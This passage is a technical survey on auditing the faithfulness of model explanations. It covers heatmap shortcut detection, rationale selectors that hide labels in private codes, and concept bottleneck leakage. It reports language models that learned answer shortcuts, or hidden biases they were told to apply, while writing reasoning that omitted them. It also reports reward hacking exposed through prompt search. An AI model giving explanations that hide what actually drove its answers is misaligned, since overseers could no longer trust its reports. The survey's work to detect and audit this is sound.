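The deep network also had a shortcut, which the researchers had missed when they looked through its heatmaps by eye. They found it by clustering the heatmaps for each class and inspecting the clusters. In one cluster of aeroplane pictures, the heatmaps highlighted the padding added to make the images square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

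Adebayo and colleagues got much worse results from heatmaps. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class in each dataset. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if the figure was below 10% for every signal. They compared heatmaps on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

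When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the heatmaps of models that relied on it resembled a map of the tag alone, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81. But the heatmaps of models that did not rely on the tag often highlighted it too. On dog photographs, the simplest gradient method scored 0.71 for models that used the tag and 0.76 for models that did not. None of the methods reliably exposed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

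Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from the two kinds of model on X-rays without the tag, to imitate an engineer who does not suspect it. For hand X-rays, three of the four heatmap methods gave similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers interpret as a failure to warn of the shortcut. By their own rule of thumb, however, scores this low mean that the heatmaps looked quite different. An engineer with no sound model for comparison could still make little use of that difference, and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

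They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating for a model that relied on a shortcut was 4. Heatmaps lowered it to 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The median fell to 2 only when participants had been warned and also saw scores for how much named concepts, such as the tag, mattered.

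These outcomes differ mostly because of which images people examined and what they did next. Lapuschkin and colleagues had pictures that contained the tag in a separate corner, and they could compare the heatmaps with those of a second model. They also tested their suspicion by cutting and pasting the tag. Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unknown shortcut by removing the pictures that contain it, which makes it harder to find than if people had the pictures but didn't suspect the shortcut. People can find an unsuspected shortcut by comparing heatmaps across a whole dataset, as they did with the aeroplane padding, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some explanation methods may work for unknown shortcuts. Heatmaps are poorly suited to finding a blurred background because it has no separate region to highlight.

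### Written reasons that omit a learned shortcut

A heatmap is at least calculated from the trained model, but a written explanation imitates human text, and people solving a maths problem do not mention its number in the exercise book. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned that number into a shortcut.

Researchers numbered hard maths problems by their answers, so a problem with the answer 42 became question 42. The prompt did not draw attention to this. They then trained two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers, and trained comparison models without the numbers. They continued training each model on the shortcut until its reward exceeded that of the comparison model. The 3B model then did well when the number matched the answer, but failed when the number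 was missing or misleading. It had learned to use the number instead of solving the problem, while still writing what looked like a solution.

Zhang and colleagues labelled a chain of thought as shortcut reasoning if the model was right with the index and wrong without it. They asked GPT-4o to pick out these chains by reading them. They also tried a detector that cuts the chain after each step and measures how concentrated the model's probabilities already are on a few answers. In shortcut cases, the probabilities tended to be concentrated from the start. The code problems in the table had the correct solution at the top of the prompt, with no explanation of what it was.

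| Detector (F1 score) | Maths, 3B | Maths, 4B | Code, 3B | Code, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the reasoning | 0.622 | 0.588 | 0.384 | 0.215 |
| Early commitment to an answer | 0.904 | 0.892 | 0.748 | 0.708 |

F1 combines the share of flagged chains that are real shortcut cases with the share of real cases that the detector flags, and a perfect score is 1. If half the chains were shortcut cases, flagging every chain would score 0.667, so the text evidently did little to help GPT-4o detect them. However, F1 doesn't measure how many chains mentioned the index. Some labels may also be wrong because answers can vary from one attempt to the next, as in hint tests.

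Shortcuts are easier to see in other models. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) describes a model trained on theory-of-mind questions (about what characters in a story believe) that had a shortcut to the answer. After training, the model's written reasoning scored 1.0 out of 10 for logical consistency, down from 4.5, while its "faithfulness" score rose from 3.2 to 9.8. Another model judged both. The paper explains that a model with the answer readily available doesn't need to make up facts, so the faithfulness score has little to do with whether the text describes how the model reached its answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* also finds more skip-step reasoning on sums with a built-in shortcut.

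Models do sometimes name the cue. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025), two vision-language models not fine-tuned on the correlation mentioned the background in 81% and 72% of Waterbirds cases. They never mentioned the corresponding cue in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. But that cue changed their accuracy by only two percentage points, compared with 18 and 13 on Waterbirds, so they had little influence to disclose.

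### Searching for shortcuts in a particular model

The first step is to list possible shortcuts. Obvious ones include the position of the right option, the length of the text and the source of an image. Less obvious ones can come from small accidents. The language model Tülu 3 had a habit of adding "I hope it is correct" to two-part maths answers, which *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced to one subset of the model's fine-tuning data. Models trained without the phrase never produced it. A shortcut for getting answers could enter in the same way, though this was only a habit of wording. A selector network that picks the rationale can also create false correlations that are absent from the original data.

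An automatic prompt optimiser can help find further candidates. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compared two ways of getting a model to exploit flaws in a task, reinforcement learning and prompt search. Prompts that produced frequent exploitation often described the trick in detail, while the models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently and mostly in passing. An auditor could therefore run a prompt search on the task a model was trained on and read the resulting prompts for tricks the model may also have learned.

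The next step is to build test cases in which the shortcut leads to a wrong answer. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions with 75% of the right answers at C. About 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after training on the original data. That model reasons in internal vectors, so it has no written explanation to check, but the test design works for any model. For questions with free-form answers, the same study used one test set with the shortcut attached to the right answer, one without the shortcut, and one with it attached to a wrong answer. The last set is the most informative, because difficulty alone wouldn't explain why a model favors that particular wrong answer.

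The auditor then compares the answers with the explanations. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the whole procedure for yes-or-no decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions:

1. A language model reads 30 sample inputs and proposes factors that might affect the decision, without seeing the tested model's responses.
2. For each factor, it writes two versions of many inputs, one with the factor and one without it. A judge model discards factors whose versions differ in other ways, which removed 42% of the candidates.
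3. The tested model decides on both versions, and the researchers count the pairs in which its decision changes.
4. Another model checks whether the reasoning in those pairs cites the factor. A factor counts as unmentioned if it appears as a reason in at most 30% of them.

McNemar's test checks whether decisions change more often in one direction than the other, since random inconsistency should change them about equally often in each. Suppose a model judges 2,500 loan applications, each with and without a certain sentence, and approves 140 only with it and 60 only without it. The sentence raises the approval rate by 80/2,500, or 3.2 percentage points. The test statistic is (140 − 60)²/(140 + 60) = 32, and a value that large would occur by chance less than once in ten million trials. Testing many factors requires a stricter threshold, so for 50 candidates a significance level of 0.05 becomes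 0.05/50 = 0.001.

Arcuschin and colleagues found unmentioned factors in all seven models they tested. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants with a minority religion, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. Gemma 3 27B favored applicants with better English by 4.8 points. The procedure detected 85% of the cases in which the researchers had instructed a model to apply a bias secretly.

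One rule that Arcuschin and colleagues use is too lenient for checking faithfulness. It counts a model as having mentioned an applicant's background if the model calls it "irrelevant", even when the background changed the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote such disclaimers, so some of what the rule counted as disclosure may have been false denial. The procedure also tests only the factors that someone or something proposes. An auditor with access to the training data can add correlations found there, but Arcuschin and colleagues could not because they worked from task inputs alone.

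### Penalising the wrong explanation

Changing the fine-tuning method does not reliably remove a shortcut. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared supervised fine-tuning with two preference-based methods on data with planted correlations. The preference-based methods could be more robust on maths, while supervised fine-tuning did better on tasks with a lot of context.

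Another approach adds the explanation to the training objective. Someone marks the part of each input that should matter, and the loss becomes

L = L_answer + λ · L_explanation

The second term grows when the heatmap falls outside the marked part, and λ sets its weight. For text, *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection* (2022) penalises the sum of the squared importance scores of suspect words and updates the list after each pass through the data.

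A model can satisfy such a penalty and keep the shortcut. Many heatmaps use gradients, which measure how much the output would respond to a tiny change in a pixel. Let t be the strength of a hospital tag in an X-ray, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and compare two possible scores for the class that goes with the tag:

f(t) = t and g(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(t − 0.5)))

Adding the tag raises both scores from about 0 to about 1. But f has a slope of 1 everywhere, while g has a slope of only about 0.0009 at t = 0 and t = 1, the only values that occur in the data. Moving from f to g therefore cuts a penalty on the squared slope from 1 to less than a millionth and removes the tag from the heatmap, even though the tag still decides the answer.

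*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) measured how far explanations and behavior change together. The researchers placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut: a colored square, a matching type of background or a tint over the whole image. Penalties on the heatmap raised the share of highlighting on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, averaged over settings, but accuracy with the shortcut randomized rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies of the images with everything but the clothing masked out raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, though it helped less with the tint, which masking cannot remove. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose λ by accuracy on the same kind of randomized images.

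In one case, the square matched the label 95% of the time. Before the researchers added heatmap penalties to the training, a heatmap that highlighted the square could accurately show that a bad model relied on it. They then trained the network with both the penalties and masked images. The network relied more on the clothing, and the heatmaps shifted to the clothing too, but they became worse at identifying the pixels that affected the answer. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that training had changed the explanation more than the behavior.

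Penalties can also change how a model computes its output. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, penalised the effect that a concept represented inside the model, such as the background, had on its output. The vision model DINOv2 then reached ceiling accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, even though it was trained on a version of Waterbirds where the background always matched the bird. This evidence comes from the model's behaviour, so it does not depend on how the explanation looks. But the method needs a way to detect the concept inside the model, and the detector can stop working if the model learns to encode the concept differently during training. Fitting a new detector recovered the concept in most settings.

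After any of these remedies, an auditor should repeat the tests in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, using cases that were not used in training or in choosing λ. Once developers have trained a model to produce heatmaps that look right, the heatmaps' appearance is no longer independent evidence about the model.

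## Training an explainer and a predictor together

Training a selector and a predictor jointly makes the answer depend on the explanation, whereas a heatmap penalty adjusts an explanation that is separate from the answer. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced this joint design for text. The selector picks words from the text as the rationale, and the predictor receives only those words. Many researchers have therefore regarded the rationales as faithful by construction. But the selector processes the whole text, so its choice of words can encode the answer.

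### The objective

Let zₜ be 1 if the selector picks word t of a text x, and 0 if it doesn't. The label y is a rating between 0 and 1. The two networks train together to minimise the average of

cost = (predictor(z, x) − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The squared error falls when the rationale is sufficient, meaning that the predictor can get the rating right from the selected words. The weight λ₁ sets the penalty for each selected word, and λ₂ sets the penalty for each switch between selected and unselected words, which favors phrases over scattered words. Nobody marks the right words in advance. During training, the selector samples selections at random, and those that lead to a low loss become more likely. The selector's only feedback is whether a selection helped the particular predictor it is training with.

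Lei and colleagues tried this on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. In about 1,000 reviews, people had marked which sentences dealt with which aspect. For appearance, 96% of the selected words came from the right sentences, compared with 81% for a model that weights words by attention and 38% for an older linear classifier. The selector had clearly found the right part of the review, but the annotations covered whole sentences, so an uninformative word such as "the" counted as correct if it came from the right sentence.

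Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, say the design's appeal is "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected words contributed nothing to the prediction. The guarantee covers the predictor's input but not the whole system, because changing an unselected word can make the selector pick different words, which can change the prediction.

### How a private code forms

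In one beer review, the complaint about the smell was "stale cereal grains dominate". The selector picked only a hyphen, yet the predictor correctly predicted "negative". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) use this case in *FR* to explain how a private code starts. An untrained selector picks arbitrary words, and the predictor fits whatever chance patterns they contain. The selector then learns to pick more words with those patterns.

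A hypothetical example shows why the process reinforces itself. Suppose there are 100 negative and 100 positive reviews, all containing hyphens, and the untrained selector picks one word or punctuation mark from each. By chance, it picks a hyphen in 30 negative reviews and 20 positive ones.

1. The predictor learns that a hyphen means a 60% chance of "negative" (30 of 50), and that any other word means about 47% (70 of 150).
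2. On a negative review, selecting a hyphen now gives a cross-entropy loss of −ln 0.60, or 0.51, and selecting another word gives 0.76. On a positive review, the hyphen gives 0.92 and another word 0.63. Training therefore makes the selector pick hyphens more often in negative reviews and less often in positive ones.
3. If the counts become 60 and 10, a hyphen means an 86% chance of "negative", and the advantage of selecting it in negative reviews grows.

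The code can become reliable only if the selector can tell negative reviews from positive ones. The selector can learn to do so because it reads the whole text, including "stale cereal grains". It therefore uses the real evidence internally, but the selected text doesn't show this. The predictor could have done just as well with "stale", but it can learn what the word means only from selections that include it. Once the hyphen gives a low loss, little error is left to learn from, much as in gradient starvation.

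A code can rely on position instead of particular words. In the next example, each review has ten words and one of three possible labels, and the selector marks the label by position.

| Review | Label | Selected word |
|---|---|---|
| the beer poured pale and the foam vanished almost immediately | Poor | 1st ("the") |
| it looks like most other lagers in a plain glass | Fair | 2nd ("looks") |
| a thick creamy head sat on this deep amber ale | Good | 3rd ("creamy") |

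Unselected words leave blanks, so the predictor receives the position along with the word. It can label every review correctly without using the word's identity. The word "creamy" looks like a sensible rationale, but the predictor would have output "good" even if the third word had been "and". The position code also gives a lower loss than selecting the evidence, because selecting "foam vanished" adds a penalty of 2λ₁, while selecting only "the" adds λ₁ and gives the same accuracy. Closing up the blanks would remove the position code, but the selector could still signal the label by which word it picks, or by how many.

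### What happened with beer reviews

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, called this failure degeneration and looked for it in the original method. They reduced the task to classifying a review's comments on appearance as positive or negative. They expected codes to form more easily with two labels than in the original experiment, where ratings gave the selector finer feedback.

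A predictor given the full text reached 82.3% accuracy on held-out reviews. The jointly trained system reached 76.4%, and its rationales tended to be color words. In a favorable review that mentioned a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it selected "dark-brown/black color". Most appearance reviews begin with the color, so a selector can divide the colors into two groups and use one group for each label. The remedy that Yu and colleagues propose raised accuracy to 80.4%, and the selected words in that review became "huge tan" and "thick lacing".

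The accuracy figures are weak evidence of a code, since a predictor might lose six points because it gets fewer words. Some colors may also be real evidence about a beer's appearance. Yu and colleagues obtained a clearer case by giving the selector a predicted label as an extra input, which makes a code easier to learn. On reviews that covered several aspects, this raised accuracy to 87.1%, almost the same as the 87.6% from the full text. But only 68% of the selected words came from the appearance sentences, compared with 86% for the original method, so the rationales had become worse.

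### Why perfect training would not help

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the training objective itself favors codes like the one in the hyphen example, so they are not just accidents of poor training. They studied methods that train one selector over a whole dataset so that it can explain each new input in a single step. Two well-known examples, L2X and INVASE, train the selector and predictor together.

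Suppose an input has D features (words or pixels) and there are K possible labels. The number of ways to select at most n features is

C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, n)

For n = 1 this is D + 1, counting the choice of selecting nothing. If the input fully determines the label and K is no larger than D, the selector can reserve a different feature for each label. The predictor can then recover the label from the position of the selected feature alone. Selecting more features can't improve the prediction, and it increases the penalty. At the optimum, the system therefore never selects more than one feature, however many the label depends on.

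The argument also holds for uncertain labels, but the selector then needs a different selection for each set of probabilities it conveys, such as "70% positive, 30% negative". An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, which gives 785 selections of at most one pixel and 307,721 of at most two, more than enough to signal both the digit and the degree of confidence. In practice, L2X classified digits with 96.0% accuracy while selecting a single pixel from each image.

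Jethani and colleagues also proved that joint training can hide features that decide which other features matter. For example, when a patient with chest pain has an abnormal blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, a heart scan may be the best guide to the patient's risk. When the test is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin result to choose between the two images without ever including troponin in the rationale. The predictor can then infer the result from which image it receives. Adding troponin to the rationale would increase the penalty without improving accuracy, so the optimal selector leaves it out, even though it affected every prediction.

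That proof assumes that each branch uses a different set of features. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, removed this assumption. Their result covers any feature that matters only through the range it falls in, whatever the number of labels, and it also covers numerical outcomes. Suppose a café sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. A faithful selector would pick the temperature every day. An alternative selector leaves it out on cool days, and its predictor treats a blank as "below 25". Both systems make the same predictions, but the alternative has a lower cost by

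λ × P(temperature below 25°C)

If 70% of days are cool, this alternative omits the temperature on 70% of days and scores better than the faithful selector on the usual objective, so the faithful selector can't be the optimum. In general, a system can omit such a feature at least as often as the feature's value falls in its most common range, without losing accuracy.

The theorem shows that such a solution exists, but not that training will find it. Ellinson and colleagues used artificial data to test whether it does. The sign of one feature decided which others mattered. Positive and negative values were equally common, so the theorem allows a system to omit this feature half the time. INVASE identified it as important in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. Nearly all of INVASE's misses were omissions of this feature. When the researchers corrected these omissions, the share of important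 features INVASE found rose from between 83% and 90% to more than 99% in all three datasets.

### Slowing the code down

Some remedies keep the objective unchanged and try to stop the predictor from settling on a code early. Liu, Wang and colleagues varied the two networks' learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. The rationales were best when the predictor's rate was about a fifth of the selector's. A slower predictor has less chance to fit the selector's early, arbitrary choices. But using the code still gives a lower loss than using the evidence, so slowing the predictor is not guaranteed to prevent it.

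In their own method, the selector and the predictor share an encoder, the part of a network that turns words into internal representations. The encoder has to process the full text for the selector, which should make it harder for the predictor to specialise in hyphens. They offer a proof that the shared encoder gives all uninformative rationales the same representation, so the predictor can't tell them apart. But one step depends on two selections being identical whenever they lead to the same prediction, which isn't true in general, so the experiments support the method better than the proof does.

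Storek and colleagues (2023) instead add noise to the selected words, which makes a code based on exact wording less reliable. Liu, Niu and colleagues compared these approaches on beer reviews. The F1 scores below, out of 100, measure the overlap between the selected words and the words that people marked. The last row adds an attacker, a third network described later.

| Method | Appearance, 10% selected | Aroma, 10% | Palate, 10% | Appearance, 20% selected | Aroma, 20% | Palate, 20% |
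|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain joint training | 48.8 | 63.7 | 58.7 | 72.1 | 49.8 | 58.8 |
| Added noise | 56.2 | 59.8 | 46.2 | 73.6 | 67.5 | 45.9 |
| Shared encoder | 50.8 | 64.2 | 60.2 | 80.2 | 69.4 | 51.7 |
| Shared encoder and attacker | 57.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 | 82.7 | 71.2 | 53.7 |

Noise improved the rationales for appearance but made those for palate much worse. The shared encoder helped in five of the six settings, sometimes by only a point or two. In the sixth, palate with longer rationales, it did worse than plain training. Each figure comes from one random seed, so small differences mean little. Higher overlap shows only that the selector picked more plausible words. The predictor could receive "foam vanished" and still base its answer on the position of those words rather than their meaning.

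### Making the code a worse solution

Other remedies change what the networks gain from a code. Yu and colleagues add another predictor, which tries to guess the label from the unselected words. If the selector picks "the" and leaves "foam vanished" behind, this complement predictor will do well. Training penalises the selector unless the complement predictor's loss exceeds the main predictor's by at least a margin h:

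penalty = max(L_main − L_complement + h, 0)

The next table shows the original selector and the selector that also receives the predicted label, each with and without the penalty. The reviews dealt only with appearance, and the rationales averaged eight words. A predictor given the full text was right 87.1% of the time.

| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from unselected words |
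|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Original | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Original, with penalty | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Given the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Given the predicted label, with penalty | 85.3% | 73.6% |

Without the penalty, the selector that received the predicted label left out words that were nearly as informative as the ones it selected. Adding the penalty reduced accuracy from the unselected words by 12 points and the main predictor's accuracy by less than two. The complement predictor's 85.8% accuracy may be slightly inflated, because the gaps in the unselected text also show which words the selector took, and the complement predictor could have learned the code from them.

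The penalty moves evidence into the rationale, but it doesn't make the main predictor use that evidence. A rationale can contain "foam vanished" and still signal the label by its position or length. Yu and colleagues prove that a selection that meets their conditions for a good rationale minimises their objective. Those conditions concern how much information the selected and unselected words carry, and a rationale that contains the evidence but also encodes the label this way satisfies them.

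Chang and colleagues (2019) train two selectors to compete. The first picks words that support a review's true label. The second picks words from reviews with the opposite label and is trained to make them pass as support for the first label. If the first selector signals "positive" by picking "the", the second can pick "the" from a negative review, which makes the signal useless. The second selector can't so easily find "delicious" in a negative beer review. This protection depends on the second selector finding whatever code the first one uses.

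Liu, Niu and colleagues similarly use an attacker to pick words that make the predictor give the wrong label, then train the predictor to answer 50/50 on those words. This is meant to counter false correlations that the selector creates. Hyphens may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but if the selector picks them only from negative ones, they predict the label perfectly in the text that reaches the predictor. Checking the original dataset for shortcuts would not reveal this correlation.

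To show that this can happen, they trained a selector to pick about 10% of the words, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments of aroma reviews reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, which they take as a sign that the fragments contain little sentiment.

Both figures have simpler explanations. Nothing led this selector to treat positive and negative reviews differently, so the 95% looks like ordinary memorisation, and the predictor did do poorly on new reviews. The 58% may understate how much sentiment the remaining words carry, because the other predictor had never been given text with 90% of its words missing.

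The attacks are better evidence. The attacker often reversed the standard predictor's answer, but its success rate fell to around 50% after the predictor trained against it. However, some successful attacks may have used real evidence, since a negative review can contain some praise.

### Taking away the predictor's chance to learn a code

Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X, which trains the predictor without the selector's choices. For each training example, the method keeps or hides each feature with equal probability, and the predictor learns to predict the label from the features that remain. The selector then learns to pick a few features from which this predictor does well. Because the random selections are unrelated to the label, the predictor can't learn to infer the label from which features were selected.

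The researchers also used the same training to test other methods. They trained a separate evaluator on inputs with randomly hidden features, then gave it the digit pixels each method selected.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| Joint training with REAL-X's optimiser | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

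With ten digits, 11.4% is close to chance. L2X's pixel contained almost no information that the evaluator could use, so L2X's own predictor must have relied on the pixel's position. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 of the X-rays, and REAL-X came first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08. The ranking suggests that REAL-X's selections are plausible, while the evaluator's scores help show whether they contain real evidence.

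Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage, but Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, show that it still leaks. They disagree partly because they define leakage differently. REAL-X's predictor can't learn an arbitrary code, but its selector still receives the whole input and can select whichever evidence points to the right answer.

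Suppose three critics each vote "good" or "bad" at random, and the label is the majority vote. After seeing one "good" vote, a predictor should assign a 75% chance to a "good" majority, because at least one of the other two critics agrees in three cases out of four. If a selector instead reads all three votes and always shows one that agrees with the majority, a predictor that hasn't learned a code still assigns 75%, but the label it favors is now always correct. The extra information comes from the selector's choice of which vote to show.

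Oosterhuis and colleagues give an exact condition for ruling this out:

P(selection | all features, label) = P(selection | selected features)

Neither the label nor the values of the unselected features may affect the chance of making that selection. The critics' selector breaks this rule because whether it shows a "good" vote from the first critic depends on how the other critics voted.

To test existing methods, the researchers built a problem with ten yes-or-no features and calculated the lowest error any selector could achieve without leakage for each average number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all had errors below this limit. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the label depended on all ten. The methods trained on every possible input, so the result shows that they can leak under favorable conditions, but not how much REAL-X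 leaks on ordinary data.

The leak also occurs without joint training. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) examines popular methods, including SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, that score each feature by its support for one chosen label. In one example, a hospital note contains the phrase "denies chest pain", and the chance of readmission based on the full note is 55%. If the explanation leaves out "denies" because the word counts against readmission, the remaining words may suggest a chance of 80%. The paper recommends methods that preserve the whole set of probabilities, including the chance that the chosen label is wrong.

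Ellinson and colleagues try to hide which values were selected. They replace each unselected value with one drawn from the data instead of leaving it blank, so the predictor can't easily tell real values from replacements. This allows joint training, and on their artificial data the method picked out the decisive feature in a median of 100% of cases. They also argue that leakage would be impossible if the replacements followed exactly the right distribution given the selected values.

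A selector chooses after seeing the input, but that argument treats the selection as fixed. Suppose the label is the result of coin A, and coin B is unrelated to it. The selector keeps B when it matches A and otherwise lets a fresh flip replace it. B matches A in half of all cases, and the fresh flip matches A in half of the rest. The value in B's place therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, even though B is irrelevant and every replacement is realistic.

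Only restricting the selector's input removes the problem entirely. Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a selector that starts with every feature hidden and reveals them in steps. Each choice depends only on values it has already revealed, and it can't undo a choice. An unselected value therefore can't have influenced the selection. For the three critics, the selector would reveal two votes, and the third only if the first two disagreed. It would need 2.5 votes on average to establish the majority, compared with one for the selector that leaks.

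The method makes its first choice without seeing any of the input, which makes it awkward for long texts where the evidence could be anywhere. It also takes many steps. On small images of digits and clothing, however, it was more accurate than REAL-X at the same number of selected pixels or patches, so avoiding leakage doesn't always reduce accuracy.

### The same fault in concept bottleneck models

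A concept bottleneck model first scores named concepts, such as "webbed feet", and then predicts the label from those scores alone. The concepts serve as its explanation. People label the concepts in the training data, so the model can't use a code as crude as the hyphen. But each score can be any number between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than whether the concept is present.

Suppose a model must tell ducks from gulls, in equal numbers, and its only concept is webbed feet. Both birds have them, so the concept doesn't help, and the best possible label loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Now suppose the concept network scores ducks 0.91 and gulls 0.99. Both scores mean "yes", but the label predictor can use the difference to separate the birds perfectly. Compared with scoring every bird 0.99, this raises the average concept loss by only about 0.04, while the label loss can fall by almost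 0.69.

How the developer trains the two stages determines whether the model can use this trick.

| Training | What the label predictor learns from | Effect on the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Scores from a concept network that trains alongside it | Training rewards the concept network for encoding the label in its scores |
| Sequential | Scores from a finished concept network | Nothing rewards the encoding, but the predictor can use any differences that exist |
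| Independent | The true yes-or-no concept labels | The predictor never learns to use such differences |

In the example, joint training favors the leak unless the concept loss is weighted more than about 16 times as heavily as the label loss. Even at larger weights, it would still favor a leak with a smaller gap between the scores. Sequential training leaks if the concept network is less sure about ducks' feet than about gulls'. With independent training, the model can only guess between ducks and gulls, which is the right result when the concept doesn't distinguish them.

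The leak also undermines one of the main attractions of these models, that an expert can improve the answer by correcting a concept. If an expert confirms that a duck has webbed feet and raises the score for that concept from 0.91 to 1, the model will change its answer from "duck" to "gull".

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) showed that learned concept scores carry information beyond the named concepts, and that natural remedies don't fully stop this. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) used heatmaps to see which parts of an image the concepts depended on, and found nothing that matched the concepts' meanings. This second result is weaker evidence because heatmaps can be unreliable.

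Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute leakage to concept lists that leave out relevant information and concept predictors that are too simple. Fixing both made models without leakage competitive in accuracy. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposed measures of leakage and found that they predict how well a model responds to corrected concepts.

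The problem can arise wherever one network writes an explanation and another learns to use it. Jethani and colleagues note that a network trained to produce a small linear model for each input could hide the answer in the coefficients. A network could also hide the answer in free-text reasons, or in words whose meanings drift under reinforcement learning.

### Testing a trained system for a private code

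An auditor can check for a code by giving the rationales to a fresh predictor that has not learned it. This predictor must train on selections that are unrelated to the label. A common mistake is to train it on the selector's own rationales. Hooker and colleagues (2019) introduced retraining of this kind to accustom the predictor to inputs with missing features, but if the selector reduces every negative review to a hyphen, the fresh predictor will learn that code as easily as the old one did.

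1. Freeze the selector and collect its rationales for inputs that neither network saw in training. Record how often the original predictor is right.
2. Train an evaluator on the original inputs with randomly hidden features, and vary how many it gets to see. If it always sees about half, it will rarely see anything like a short rationale. Half of a 145-word beer review is about 72 words, give or take 6, so a 14-word rationale would be almost ten standard deviations away.
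3. Check the evaluator on random selections of the same length as the rationales. Its stated confidence should match how often it is right. With few features, the auditor can also train a separate model for every possible selection. Jethani and colleagues did this for 11 features, which took 2,048 models per dataset, and the evaluator's AUROC was at most 0.027 too low.
4. Give the evaluator the selector's rationales and compare its accuracy with the original predictor's. Suppose the original is right on 87% of reviews, the evaluator on 60%, and the evaluator given random words on 58%. The rationales then contain hardly more usable evidence than random words, and most of the original predictor's success must come from something else.
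5. Compare the evaluator's confidence with its accuracy on those rationales. If the selector doesn't leak, an evaluator that is 75% confident should be right about 75% of the time. In the example of the three critics, it would be right every time. This check can reveal a selector that picks convenient evidence, which the comparison in step 4 would miss.

In step 4, REAL-X fell from 93.8% to 86.7% on the digits, even though its predictor had also trained on random selections and couldn't have learned a code. Its selector had probably adapted to quirks of that one predictor. A loss of a few points is therefore weak evidence of a private code, but a fall from 96.0% to 11.4% is hard to explain any other way.

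For a concept bottleneck model, the fresh predictor should learn from the true concept labels. If it is far less accurate using those labels than the original model is using its own concept scores, the scores probably carry extra information.

Two tests on the original system can then show how the leak works. To test for a position code, the auditor replaces the selected word with a neutral one in the same place and runs only the predictor. If "the", "and" and "creamy" in third place all produce the answer "good", the answer doesn't depend on which of those words is there. To test for an omitted feature, the auditor changes something outside the rationale, such as the troponin result, and runs both networks again. If the answer changes, that feature influenced it even though the explanation left it out.

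## Comparing checkpoints and random seeds

During training, a language model can develop a private code, or it can begin by using its written reasoning and later stop. Testing only the finished model won't show when either change happened or whether another training run would have ended the same way. To find out, an auditor needs checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and repeat runs with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the model's starting weights and the order of its data.

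### Sums with errors in the written step

The most detailed record of such a change comes from *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, in which Wang, Alazali and Zhong trained small transformers from scratch on two million sums like this one:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The first expression is the question, the second is the written step, and the last number is the answer. All arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. The standard model had three layers and was trained for 62,500 updates.

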